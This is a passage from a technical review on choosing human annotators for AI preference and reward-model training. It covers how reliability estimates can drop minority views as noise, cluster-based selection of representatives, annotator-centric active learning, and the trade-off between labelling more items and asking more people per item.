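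Having to estimate β reduces the gain further. With 14 groups and 22 topics, a developer starting from nothing would have to spend part of the budget on estimating 308 values. Liu and colleagues set each group's β to 1 on one topic to fix the scale, which assumes that all the groups are equally reliable on that topic. PRISM's raters judged responses to their own questions, so we can't tell from the records how someone from another group would have judged the same pair.

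Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimality reduces overall uncertainty, whereas developers usually want to know which answer is better. Suppose the difference in quality between two answers is somewhere between 1 and 5 for one pair, and between −0.2 and 0.4 for another. D-optimal design tends to favor the first pair because its range is wider, even though the better answer is already clear. Zhao and Jun would ask about the second pair. Their methods needed fewer judgments than existing ones on real preference data.

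Their argument also affects the choice of annotator, which their paper does not discuss. In a near-tie, p(1 − p) is close to 1/4, so information is about β²/4 and keeps rising with β. A developer who concentrates on near-ties therefore has little reason to use less reliable people and should normally ask the most reliable ones.

Even choosing which comparisons to ask about can fail when several people supply the answers. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared active and random selection on simulated control tasks. Active selection often helped when one artificial annotator gave all the answers. With real preferences from a crowd, none of the active methods beat its random counterpart. The methods assumed a single annotator, so differences between people may have distorted their estimates of which comparisons were uncertain. However,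 none of the methods learned the crowd's preferences well.

### How dissent becomes noise

Assuming shared preferences is reasonable for questions with a right answer, and for annotators whose job is to extend the designers' judgment. In both cases there is one standard, and β measures how well a person's answers match it. Freedman and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and Barnett and colleagues leave differing preferences to future work. The assumption causes problems when a developer uses these methods to learn what different groups want.

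Suppose a minority's preferences are the reverse of everyone else's. Where the others see a gap of s between two answers, members of the minority see −s, so they pick the answer the others prefer less than half the time. The β that best fits their choices is negative, but these models don't allow negative values, so the estimate is zero, the same as for someone who answers at random. The information from a comparison, β² p(1 − p), is then always zero, so the algorithm never selects members of the minority.

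In the invented population, let cluster A's β be 1. Its 90% approval of the disputed kind of answer then implies a gap of 2.2. Cluster B approves half the time, so its β is 0. Cluster C approves 10% of the time, which would give it a β of −1, but the model raises this to 0. Each answer from A carries information of 0.09 and answers from B and C carry none, so all ten places go to A. This excludes 30% of the population, and the developer measures approval at about 90% instead of 74% and trains on a gap of 2.2 instead of 1.05.

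Asking C anyway would not help. During fitting, β also multiplies each answer's influence on the weights, so answers from a person with a β of zero don't affect the reward model.

C's answers are no more random than A's, and C counts as irrational only because A supplied more of the data. If most of the early judgments had come from C, the best fit would give C a β of 1 and A a β of 0. B's β would still be 0, so the algorithm would ignore 90% of the population. On questions of taste, a high β can reflect little more than agreement with whoever gave the most answers.

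Letting β vary by topic makes the exclusion more precise. Suppose C agrees with A on nine comparisons in ten and disagrees only on the disputed topic. With a single β, C's members pick the majority's answer 82% of the time and get a β of 0.69. The model treats them as slightly careless but still uses their answers. With a separate β for each topic, their β stays at 1 wherever they agree with A and falls to zero on the disputed topic.

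An unlucky start can have the same effect on people who do share the majority's preferences. An annotator with a β of 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time when the gap is 1. After ten such comparisons, there is a 10% chance that this annotator has been right five times or fewer, in which case the estimated β is zero. If the algorithm never selects that person again, the estimate stays at zero.

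Liu and colleagues tested their method with wrong β values, and it held up. But they only added to the true values, by up to 3, so they did not test what happens when a method wrongly gives someone a β near zero, which is the error that excludes people.

### An old habit in statistics

The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces the practice of treating disagreement as unreliability to a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method assumes that each item has one hidden true label and estimates each annotator's error rate from how often their answers differ from that label. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) combined that approach with the Bradley-Terry model and a price for each comparison, well before anyone applied active teacher selection to AI training. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical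 Guarantees* (2026) explains that newer ranking models give less weight to annotators with a very small reliability parameter because their comparisons are nearly random.

Some researchers deliberately treat dissent as a defect. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on training image generators, tries to correct the "negative influence of minority preferences" in crowd-sourced data. It acknowledges that an unusual judgment may be a mistake or a different subjective view, yet it aims to bring the labels closer to what the general public would say. That goal is defensible if the developer wants a system that suits most people, but the developer should then describe the change as a choice of whom to serve, not as the removal of errors.

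*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by inattention, unclear instructions and other errors (noise) from disagreement that comes from annotators' beliefs and experiences (signal). A model with one shared set of scores and a β for each person cannot separate the two.

Some direct evidence suggests that disagreement is often more than inattention. The hate-speech dataset that Muhumuza and colleagues examined also records which words led each annotator to a label. Many pairs of annotators highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels. They had evidently read the post and drawn the line between "hateful" and "offensive" in different places, so lowering their β in a model would misrepresent them.

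### Letting preferences differ

Allowing β to be negative would make the algorithm start asking C again, but it would use C's answers to help the developer learn what A wants. The survey by Liu and colleagues defines β as any real number. Because the formula for information squares β, a member of C with a β of −1 is exactly as informative as a member of A with a β of 1. But with a negative β, the score of an answer would go up every time someone from C rejected it.

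A better fix is to give each group its own scores. An answer from C then reduces uncertainty about C's preferences, which answers from other groups cannot do. Under D-optimal design, with one unknown gap per group, the determinant is the product of the total information about each gap. For a fixed number of answers, that product is largest when every group gives the same number, regardless of group size. Ten answers would be split four, three and three, and any of the three groups could give the four.

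Other definitions of informativeness give different splits. Minimising the average variance of the three gaps would take four people from A, two from B and four from C. The opening example, which aimed to estimate each cluster's approval rate, took three, four and three. All of these splits include C, so the number of people taken from C depends far more on the model than on the design criterion.

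If the developer knows people's traits but not their clusters, a personalised reward model can replace separate scores. In the survey's version, the score of an answer is vᵀΘφ, where φ lists the answer's features, v lists facts about the annotator, and Θ is a table of coefficients that turns those facts into personal weights. Someone unlike the people asked so far is then informative, because there is little evidence about the coefficients that apply to them. This works only if v contains whatever causes the disagreement. If C's members differ from A's in their sense of humor and v records only age and sex, the model will again treat C's answers as noise.

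The developer can also infer the groups from the answers, but this requires asking each person several questions. If an annotator judges ten comparisons of the disputed kind, there is a 93% chance that a member of C will approve at most twice, but only a 5% chance that a person answering at random will do so. Ten answers are therefore usually enough to distinguish a dissenter from someone answering at random, while one answer gives the developer almost no information. *NUTMEG* (2025) warns that existing models of annotator competence treat consensus as correct, so they may drop valid disagreement from minority groups. It proposes a model that filters out noise while keeping genuine disagreement.

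These models have many more quantities to estimate. Three sets of scores need roughly three times as much data as one, unless the groups mostly agree and the model can use one group's data to help estimate another's scores. The developer also has to decide how to use the results. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists four possible targets: the average preference, each subgroup's preference, a personal preference, and some robust combination. It notes that it isn't always clear when sparse and conflicting comparisons are enough to identify them.

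A cheaper safeguard is to limit the selection rule. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β may correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and suggest auditing the estimates for bias and guaranteeing each group a share of the questions. A developer could also assign a tenth of all questions at random. With a budget of 5,000 judgments, about 50 of the 500 random ones would come from cluster C. If those 50 concerned the disputed kind of answer, C's measured approval would be near 10%, with a standard error of about 4 points, far below the 50% expected from people answering at random.

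## Choosing a few people to stand for clusters of opinion

A developer can give each group its own scores only if it can find the groups. It might then also save money by asking one or two people from each group and predicting how the others would have answered. This has worked in tests on opinion surveys, although choosing the right people contributed only a small part of the gain. The evidence is much weaker for judgments of AI answers.

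### Finding the clusters

The simplest way to find clusters is to compare people's past answers. Polis, a tool for large online discussions from the Computational Democracy Project, does this with an algorithm called k-means. The algorithm places k provisional centers, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each center to the average position of its members, and repeats until nobody changes cluster. The algorithm doesn't choose k, so Polis tries several values and keeps the one whose clusters best explain the data, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *K-means*. The project acknowledges that there is no single right way to detect opinion groups.

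Suppose everyone in the invented population judges ten comparisons of the disputed kind, and clusters A, B and C are centered on approval rates of 90%, 50% and 10%. About a third of B's members would land on or beyond a boundary with A or C by chance, and with 20 comparisons 12% still would. If instead half of B's members firmly like these answers and half firmly dislike them, B disappears as a cluster because its members answer like those of A or C.

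New annotators have no past answers, so a developer has to start from their traits. Suh, Moon and Chang (2025), in *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation*, tested how well traits predict answers. On OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion polls, their model predicted 50.7% of people's answers from demographic traits alone and 57.0% when it also had 40% of each person's answers. On Twin-2K, a set of questions about economic choices and personality, the figures were 62.5% and 66.6%. People asked the Twin-2K questions twice gave the same answer 81.7% of the time, so even with some of their answers, the model missed a lot that was stable about them. Suh and colleagues also found wide variation among people in the same demographic group.

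### Choosing the question and the people

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Whom to Query for What*, built a system that chooses both whom to ask and what to ask them. One part is a language model trained on survey records to predict a person's next answer from their traits and earlier answers. The other is a graph neural network, whose graph links each person to their traits and the answers they gave. The network combines information from those linked traits and answers to give each person a position, written as a list of numbers. During training it learns to predict links that the researchers hid, and people who tend to answer alike end up close together.

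Each round has four steps:

1. For every candidate question, the language model simulates people's answers and estimates how much those answers would reduce uncertainty about a separate set of target questions. The system picks the question with the largest total reduction, known as the expected information gain.
2. It sorts people by position into as many clusters as it can afford to ask people, and puts the question to the person at the center of each cluster.
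3. It adds their answers to the graph, updates everyone's position and predicts how the people it didn't ask would have answered.
4. It adds these predictions to the record alongside the real answers and starts the next round.

The invented population can illustrate information gain. Before asking a randomly chosen person anything, a developer would expect a 74% chance that they approve of the disputed kind of answer. That is 0.83 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. If the person approves of one such answer, the chance that they approve of another rises to 84%, and if they reject it, the chance falls to 47%. One question therefore lowers the average uncertainty about that person to 0.74 bits, an information gain of about 0.09 bits.

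Ding and colleagues tested the system by replaying recorded answers from three datasets: OpinionQA, Twin-2K and the 2024 Cooperative Election Study (CES), a large survey of Americans. From the CES, they used 3,326 people and 30 questions about whether to support or oppose a policy. They trained the system on people from the US South and tested it on people from the West. Each trial had 20 questions the system could ask and five target questions it never asked. The score was the share of target answers it predicted correctly.

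When the system could ask 10% of people in each round, its accuracy on the CES was 17.1% higher than the strongest baseline's after one round and 12.6% higher after four. These gains are relative, so if the baseline's accuracy were 70%, a 12.6% gain would put the system's at about 79%.

### How much choosing people adds

Those figures don't measure the benefit of choosing people, because none of the baselines used the graph to fill in missing answers. Two didn't fill them in at all, and the third had the language model guess each person's answers separately. The main text does test the graph without any answers, but that compares asking the chosen people with asking nobody. The comparison a developer needs is in the appendix, where the researchers keep the graph and ask randomly chosen people instead. It gives these accuracies after four rounds:

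| People asked in each round | CES, everyone | CES, hardest tenth | OpinionQA, everyone | OpinionQA, hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 76.0% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 22.0% |
| 30%, at random | 78.4% | 64.1% | 48.0% | 39.8% |
| 30%, cluster centers | 79.0% | 68.4% | 48.4% | 43.0% |
| 50%, at random | 79.3% | 71.4% | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| 50%, cluster centers | 80.1% | 78.0% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Everyone | 80.6% | 86.1% | 50.7% | 68.7% |

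Choosing cluster centers instead of random people adds 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points, a relative gain of about 1%. There is no such comparison for the 10% budget behind the headline figures, or for Twin-2K, but most of the headline gain probably comes from the graph. With a 10% budget, the system's accuracy on the CES was presumably no higher than the 79.0% it reached with 30%, so a lead of 12.6% would put the strongest baseline at about 70% or lower. The graph reached 76.0% before anyone was asked a question.

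The advantage over random selection looks better when measured by how many people must be asked. If accuracy rises steadily between the two random sample sizes, a developer would have to ask about 43% of people at random on the CES to match the accuracy of asking 30% chosen from cluster centers. On OpinionQA, the figure is about 38%. Reductions of that size would matter in a large project, although the table gives no margins of error.

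The gains are concentrated among people who are hard to predict. The "hardest tenth" are the people for whom accuracy improves most when the system sees their own answers instead of guessing them. On the CES, this tenth accounts for about 70% of the total advantage over random selection at the 30% budget and about 80% at the 50% budget. Part of the improvement in the table follows from the definition, since the researchers picked this group because seeing their answers improves accuracy. These people don't necessarily hold minority views. Ding and colleagues say they may be atypical, weakly connected to others in the graph, or uncertain.

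The researchers did not compare their method with a stratified sample, which would have been a harder test. Before anyone answers, two people with the same recorded traits have the same position in the graph, so the network predicts the same answers for both until the system asks one of them. The system therefore chooses among people it hasn't yet asked based on their traits, much as stratified sampling does. If a member of cluster C has the traits of a typical member of A, the system will treat that person as a member of A until it happens to ask them.

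### What the centers leave out

The person at the center of a cluster is its most typical member, so the method tends to pass over people at the edges. It can also miss a whole group when only a few people can be asked. Suppose a developer positions people in the invented population by their cluster's approval rate and can ask only two of them. K-means would keep A separate and merge B with C. Because B is twice as large as C, the center of the merged cluster would be closer to B, and the developer would ask someone from B and no one from C.

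The method also asks one person per cluster, whatever the cluster's size. Ding and colleagues don't weight the clusters, but each still counts in proportion to its size because the system predicts an answer for every member. The estimate therefore relies heavily on a few people. If a developer asked one person from each of A, B and C and copied each answer to the rest of that person's cluster, the estimated approval rate would be right on average, at 74%. Its standard error would be 23 points, because a single member of A would decide the answer for 70% of the population. The graph does better than copying because it also uses traits and patterns from the training data.

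Small groups are also at a disadvantage when the system chooses questions. It adds up the information gain across everyone, so it ranks a question worth 0.09 bits for each of 100 people above one worth 0.5 bits for each of the ten people in C and nothing for the rest.

Ding and colleagues prove that choosing the best question and then the best people, one round at a time, yields at least a fixed fraction of the information that perfect planning would, 43% under the most favorable assumptions. But the proof excludes questions whose value is concentrated in an arbitrarily small group, and a developer might need such questions to find a rare view. It also assumes that the system picks the most informative set of people, which cluster centers only approximate.

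### When predictions can replace answers

Accurate predictions of individual answers can still give a misleading picture of a population. In the invented population, a model that predicts approval for everyone is right 74% of the time, but it puts approval at 100% instead of 74%. A model that knows the clusters and always predicts the likelier answer is right 82% of the time, but it misses all the disagreement within clusters A and C. So the predicted probabilities matter as well as the predicted answers. Ding and colleagues report that their system's probabilities were also better than the baselines'.

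A model can also have the opposite problem of matching the average while getting individuals wrong. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, studied "digital twins," language models that answer as particular people after reading their earlier responses. They reconstructed 12 behavioral studies with Twin-2K participants and found that twins could match average results while giving little information about which people differed from the average. The average would be the same even if the twins' answers were shuffled among the participants. Newer models and more detailed personal information did not reliably reduce the number of real answers needed.

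Wang and colleagues build on a method called prediction-powered inference, which uses real answers to correct the predictions:

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) among the people asked

The second term removes any consistent error. The method reduces the number of real answers needed only if the predictions are higher for the people who actually approve. In the invented population, if the developer knows everyone's cluster and predicts each cluster's approval rate, precision improves as much as it would with proportional stratified sampling. If the developer predicts 74% for everyone, precision does not improve.

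This correction works only if people are chosen at random, or at least with known probabilities. Cluster centers don't qualify, because errors among typical people may be a poor guide to errors at the edges. A developer could instead draw people at random within each cluster, as Fair Greedy Capture does, and weight their answers by the cluster's size. The developer would lose some of the advantage of asking typical people but would get an estimate it can check.

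### From survey answers to judgments of AI

Ding and colleagues used CES questions about policy, not judgments of AI outputs. The traits they used included party and political ideology, so it is unsurprising that traits helped. A choice between two chatbot answers may depend more on accuracy, length or tone. They also kept only people who had answered every selected question. Annotators in a training project often judge entirely different comparisons, which leaves little overlap from which to infer clusters.

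Several research groups have tried to learn individual preferences from a few comparisons of AI answers. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) learn a few basic scoring rules from many people and describe each person by the weight that person gives each rule. For a new person, the method only has to learn the weights. They reported 71% accuracy for new users in the PRISM dataset after about four comparisons per person, compared with 61% for a single shared reward model.

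Those figures are unreliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the released code stored preferred answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer by its punctuation. When they corrected the formatting, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model they started from. Correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that the bug had affected the published results.

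Eldagla and colleagues then split each person's scores into a part shared by everyone and a personal part. They tested this on PRISM and on Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries. For 200 people in Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, removing all the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For 60 new people, fitting a personal part to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and even fitting it to 50 did not improve on the shared scores.

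The method can find personal differences when they are strong. When the researchers planted opposing preferences for two groups in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They caution that the method could have missed weaker preferences, or ones that their reward model represents differently. The result means that a developer can't assume clusters will be easy to find in ordinary preference data, but it doesn't show that people agree about AI answers.

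### Whom a personalized reward model could ask

Most of these methods choose questions for a given person and leave the choice of people to chance. Bose and colleagues split PRISM's users at random. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) shows each new user the pair of answers for which that user's preference is hardest to predict from the data on them so far. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes an earlier method that also selects questions to learn a user's hidden type quickly. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) pools comparisons from different annotators to serve one of them, then chooses what else to ask that person.

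In *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, Fukuda and Inoue (2026) treat all respondents as one group, but part of their method would be useful for choosing people. They multiply a question's information gain by the chance that anyone will answer it. A developer could likewise multiply the information expected from each annotator by the chance that they will respond, since even a perfect representative provides no information without answering.

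Theory gives some guidance on how many people to ask. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) derive a limit on the gap between a reward model's error on its training data and its error on the population. For a fixed number of judgments, the limit is lowest when each judgment comes from a newly drawn person. As with the prolific workers in Bai and colleagues' project, a developer learns less from extra judgments by the same people than from judgments by new ones.

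Learning an individual's preferences calls for more than the single judgment per person favored by Barreto and colleagues' limit. In tests with simulated raters, their model adapted well to a new person after 30 comparisons. A developer could meet both needs by asking many people a few questions each to learn what preferences have in common, and asking a smaller number of people enough questions to work out where each person's preferences fit.

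One person per cluster is probably too few. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives an upper limit on the error for a new type of person. The limit shrinks as the developer collects more comparisons and asks more people of that type, but more comparisons from one person don't remove the part that depends on the number of people. *PAFO* (2026) trains a reward model on everyone's data and then further on a minority group's, because the first model mostly learns what the majority likes. This requires group labels and enough data from the minority, so a developer using it would have a reason to recruit more people from groups with few judgments.

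A developer could test whether clusters are worth using by giving everyone in the annotator pool the same 20 comparisons. With 1,000 people, that takes 20,000 judgments. If choosing people then saved as much as it did on the CES, where asking 30% of people worked as well as asking about 43%, the developer would save 130 judgments on each later question and make up for the initial 20,000 after about 154 questions. Those first judgments could also help train the reward model. But if the clusters predict new comparisons no better than one shared set of scores, the developer should go back to a random or stratified sample.

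## Choosing annotators to capture disagreement

Cluster centers are typical people, so a developer who asks only them can miss unusual views. Random selection finds those views, but it takes many people. In the invented population, where cluster C makes up 10%, a developer would have to ask 29 random people about an item to have a 95% chance of reaching a member of C. For a view that 2% of people hold, it would take 149. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to pick the people most likely to disagree.

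### Four rules for picking the next person

Ordinary active learning picks the texts that should teach a model most and collects labels for them from everyone available. In *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024), van der Meer, Falk and colleagues added a choice of person. In each round, their method picks a batch of texts, chooses one person to label each text, adds the labels to the training data and retrains the model. They compared four rules for choosing the person:

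- Random: pick anyone.
- Rarest label: find the label that people have used least so far, and pick the person who has used it most.
- Unfamiliar text: pick the person whose earlier texts are least like this one in meaning.
- Least similar: pick the person who differs most from the others available, judging by the texts they have labeled and the labels they gave.

All the rules except random choice are designed to collect majority and minority labels in roughly equal numbers, a goal van der Meer and colleagues take from Rawls. This can distort estimates of what the population thinks. Suppose a developer applies the rarest-label rule to the disputed kind of answer. Rejections are rarer than approvals, so the developer keeps asking members of C until the two counts are equal, then alternates between C and A, whose members approve most often. Measured approval ends up near 50% instead of 74%.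 The developer almost never asks members of B, so weighting can't fully correct the figure.

### Measuring how well a model fits the people it fits worst

Van der Meer and colleagues tested the rules by feeding previously recorded labels to TinyBERT, a small text classifier trained to predict the spread of labels for each text. Their main measure was Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the predicted and recorded spreads match and increases as they differ more. They also compared the predictions with each annotator's labels and averaged the results for the 10% of annotators whom the model fitted worst.

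A model can improve this worst-served score just by becoming less certain, without learning anything about those people. Suppose it correctly predicts that 74% of the population will approve of an answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, its divergence is zero from the population and 0.54 from a person who rejects the answer. If it predicts 50% instead, its divergence from that person falls to 0.31, while its divergence from the population rises to 0.04. Van der Meer and colleagues saw the reverse during training, when the worst-served score got worse as their models learned the true spread of labels.

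The F1 score is therefore useful too. It runs from 0 to 100 and depends on whether the model's most likely label is correct, so a model can't raise it just by spreading probability across several labels.

### Safety, moral values and hate speech

The clearest results come from DICES, a set of 990 chatbot conversations with about 73 safety judgments each, from a pool of 172 people.

| Who labels each conversation | Overall divergence | Worst-served divergence | Worst-served F1 | Judgments saved |
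|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, random | 0.100 | 0.453 | 16.7 | 36.8% |
| One person, rarest label | 0.101 | 0.450 | 15.5 | 32.7% |
| One person, unfamiliar text | 0.103 | 0.447 | 16.4 | 35.5% |
| One person, least similar | 0.142 | 0.370 | 16.9 | 30.0% |
| Everyone, one batch at a time | 0.112 | 0.425 | 13.3 | 0.1% |
| Everyone, all at once | 0.105 | 0.479 | 12.3 | – |

Picking the least similar person instead of a random one cut the divergence for the worst-served people from 0.453 to 0.370 but raised the overall divergence from 0.100 to 0.142. The F1 score for the worst-served people hardly changed. The model probably became less certain about everyone without getting much better at predicting the people it served worst.

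The least-similar rule also collected too much disagreement. By the end of training, its labels showed roughly the right level of disagreement for 17% of conversations, compared with 64% under random choice. After the first 10,000 labels, or about 13 per conversation, the least-similar rule was slightly ahead, at 32% compared with 27%. Looking for dissent may therefore help a little when a developer can collect only a few labels per item.

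The savings in the last column are relative to using every judgment in the training data. Random choice saved more than any other rule in the table, so the saving comes from asking one person at a time. The test's design also ensured a saving of at least 30%, because each run's 50 rounds of 792 judgments, plus a starting round, used only about 70% of the training judgments. The least-similar rule saved exactly this minimum because its best model came in the final round.

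Small differences in the table probably mean little. Every round covered all 792 training conversations, so it shouldn't have mattered whether the method picked conversations at random or by the model's uncertainty. Yet for the unfamiliar-text rule, switching to uncertainty raised the worst-served F1 score from 16.4 to 18.4 and the saving from 35.5% to 38.2%.

On the other two datasets, the rules for choosing people made little difference. One dataset contains tweets that 23 people labeled for moral values such as care and loyalty, and the other contains social media comments that about 7,800 people rated for hate speech. Each text had only three or four labels, so there were few people to choose from. For judgments of care, choosing one person at a time saved at most 5.6%, while picking uncertain tweets and asking everyone saved 12.7%.

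The worst-served measure also works badly on these datasets. It covers the worst-served tenth of annotators, which is about two people when there are 23. On hate speech, the worst-served F1 score was zero for every method. Van der Meer and colleagues attribute this to high disagreement, but each person had rated only about seven comments, and a tenth of the comments were in the test set, so many people's scores must have depended on one or two ratings.

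### A separate output for each annotator

Wang and Plank (2023), in *ACTOR*, choose each text and its annotator together. Their classifier processes a text once, then uses a separate output, or "head", for each annotator to predict that person's label. One of their rules selects the pair of text and annotator with the least certain prediction, and that annotator then labels the text.

Even if the heads had learned the invented population perfectly, this rule would keep asking members of B, because their answers are the hardest to predict. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about texts, that a model's uncertainty about a text may be correct if people disagree about it. The paper describes an alternative that picks the texts where the model's uncertainty differs most from the expected disagreement among people.

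Wang and Plank tested ACTOR on 1,120 tweets about Brexit, each labeled by the same six people, and on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, with labels from 18 people. ACTOR performed nearly as well with about 30% of the judgments as with all of them. One version scored 52.3 on predicting the majority label, compared with 55.8 for training on all the judgments.

However, ACTOR recommends a rule that finds the texts where the heads are most uncertain as a group, then asks every available annotator to label them. The rule that picks individual annotators worked well on only one of the two datasets. ACTOR is therefore better evidence for choosing texts than for choosing people.

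Separate heads also need plenty of labels from each person. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, compared them with other designs on 9,814 tweets, each with five labels from crowd workers. The heads predicted individuals' labels with an F1 score of 61.9, below the 66.8 of a single model trained on majority labels. A third design learns a list of numbers for each person, adds it to the numbers that represent the text, and uses one output for everyone. It scored 69.7, so a developer with many occasional annotators would probably do better with it than with separate heads.

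### From small classifiers to language models

Both selection methods are early work with small classifiers, and both were tested by reusing labels that people had already given. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, come closer to current practice. Their method uses a large language model's ratings as stand-ins for human ones, and collects a limited number of human judgments from the demographic groups for which the model's ratings are least accurate. For politeness and offensiveness, this gave better estimates for hard-to-model groups than spreading the judgments evenly.

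The approach resembles Neyman allocation but uses the model's errors instead of the spread of answers. It could save a developer from paying for human judgments that a language model already predicts well. But Mehrotra and colleagues want to estimate what groups think, and a better estimate doesn't guarantee a better reward model.

The methods that Liu and colleagues review for reward models choose annotators by expertise or optimal design, and neither approach selects for disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses disagreement by training reward models with one to eight billion parameters to predict both the average and the spread of scores for each answer. But it takes the annotators as given, so it doesn't test whether choosing different people would help.

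### More items, or more people per item?

With a fixed budget, the best way to estimate the average approval rate across all items is to ask one person about each, because a judgment on a new item adds more information than a second judgment on an old one. But a developer who wants to know which items people dispute needs several judgments on each, and even three are unreliable. Three people will all agree 25% of the time about an item that splits the population in half, and will disagree 27% of the time about an item that splits it 90 to 10.

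Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured how much extra people help in training. The data were 3,113 pairs of sentences, and 100 people had judged whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second. Training on all 100 labels worked better than training on the majority label alone. Smaller numbers of people delivered part of that improvement:

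| People per item | Matching the spread of labels | Recognizing disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

A few people are enough to estimate the share of the most common label, which largely determines how well a model matches the spread of labels. Recognizing disputed items also requires good estimates of the rarer labels. The pattern was similar on DICES, where using three people achieved 90% of the improvement in matching the spread and 62% of the improvement in recognizing disputed items. Kohli used the same items throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra judgments would have been better used on new items.

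Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, fixed the total number of judgments. They simulated two AI models, one that answers as people do and one that is slightly worse, and looked for the split between items and people that most reliably reveals the difference. With the right measure, 1,000 judgments or fewer were enough on every dataset, almost always with more than ten people per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that testers should add items if they care about the majority's answer and people if they care about the range of opinion.

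That simulation treated all judgments as independent, although the same people usually judge many items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) kept track of who gave each judgment. On a 350-conversation version of DICES, this raised the best number of people per item from 40 to 100 for one measure of how well a model matches the spread of labels. On a dataset of toxic comments, one person per item was still best for four measures based on majority votes.

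A budget of 1,000 judgments covers only ten conversations if 100 people rate each one. Ten were enough in the simulation because the researchers scattered the worse model's errors at random across all the conversations. A real model may go wrong on only a few topics, and ten conversations could easily miss them all.

These two studies concern testing finished models, and a developer who is training one has more reason to spread judgments across many texts. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, predicted one annotator's emotion label for a line of dialogue from other annotators' labels for the same line. In three datasets, the second label improved the prediction only 32% to 38% as much as the first. In Wang and Plank's preliminary results, however, asking everyone about fewer texts generally worked better than asking one person about more. Their texts had as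 few as three labels each, so their results don't support asking dozens of people about each text.

The number of people can also vary from item to item. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of preferences between responses in text and audio, one person's rating matched the full panel's winner for 76% to 78% of prompts when AI ratings of the responses differed widely, and for about half when they were close. The paper suggests asking two people in the first case and three in the second. This makes sense for finding the majority's favorite, but it could miss a minority that strongly disagrees with a clear winner, especially if the AI ratings mostly reflect majority taste.

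For a standard reward model, which learns a single set of scores, one or two people are probably enough for most items. To find out where people disagree, a developer could also have 20 or more people judge each item in a small random set. With 10,000 judgments, 20 people could judge each of 100 items, leaving enough for single judgments on another 8,000.

### Telling dissent from mistakes

A rule that selects unusual annotators will also select careless ones. Suppose nearly all annotators approve of a certain kind of answer 95% of the time, but a few click at random. Those few reject it half the time, ten times as often as the others, so the rarest-label rule keeps sending them questions. Conversely, methods that select reliable annotators can exclude people who really disagree.

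According to Gruber and colleagues, most methods treat all variation in labels as error or all of it as genuine disagreement, and both ACTOR and annotator-centric active learning do the latter. Van der Meer and colleagues acknowledge that collecting every label equally can make a model too sensitive to noise and to very small minorities.

A developer might trust disagreement on some topics, such as offensiveness, but not on others, such as grammar. Gruber and colleagues warn that this can be circular, since people often call a task subjective because annotators disagree about it. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when experts keep disagreeing, the concept they are labeling is often ambiguous. That is a good reason not to dismiss experts' disagreements, but it doesn't show whether a particular rare label is a mistake.

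Repeated questions provide more direct evidence. A member of C who rejects the disputed kind of answer 90% of the time will respond the same way both times in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²), while a random clicker will do so in 50%. If a developer repeats 20 questions and keeps everyone who gives the same response both times on at least 14 of them, 95% of C's members will pass and only 6% of the clickers. The test doesn't penalize unpopular views, though it would exclude members of B if each of them is undecided.

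Real annotators may be much less consistent than C. In the small study of memory described earlier, people chose the same side after three days only 68% of the time. The cutoff of 14 would exclude nearly half of annotators with that level of consistency. A developer should therefore use comparisons that most people find easy, and set the cutoff after seeing how consistently ordinary annotators answer them. The gap between the two rounds must also be long enough for people to forget their first response.

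The developer can also check whether a model predicts a person's unusual labels on new items, since random slips can't be predicted from who made them. On the tweets, Mokhberian and colleagues' model predicted individual labels about three points better than the model that gave everyone the same prediction, which suggests that some of the disagreement was systematic. But consistent misreadings of the instructions are also predictable, so the developer would still need to check people's reasons, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did.

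Repeated questions add relatively few judgments when a project relies on regular annotators. Asking each of the 172 people in DICES 20 repeated questions would add 3,440 judgments to about 72,000, or less than 5%. In the hate speech data, asking about 7,800 people 20 each would add more than 150,000 judgments to a dataset of 58,000.

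## What rating studies show about differences between people

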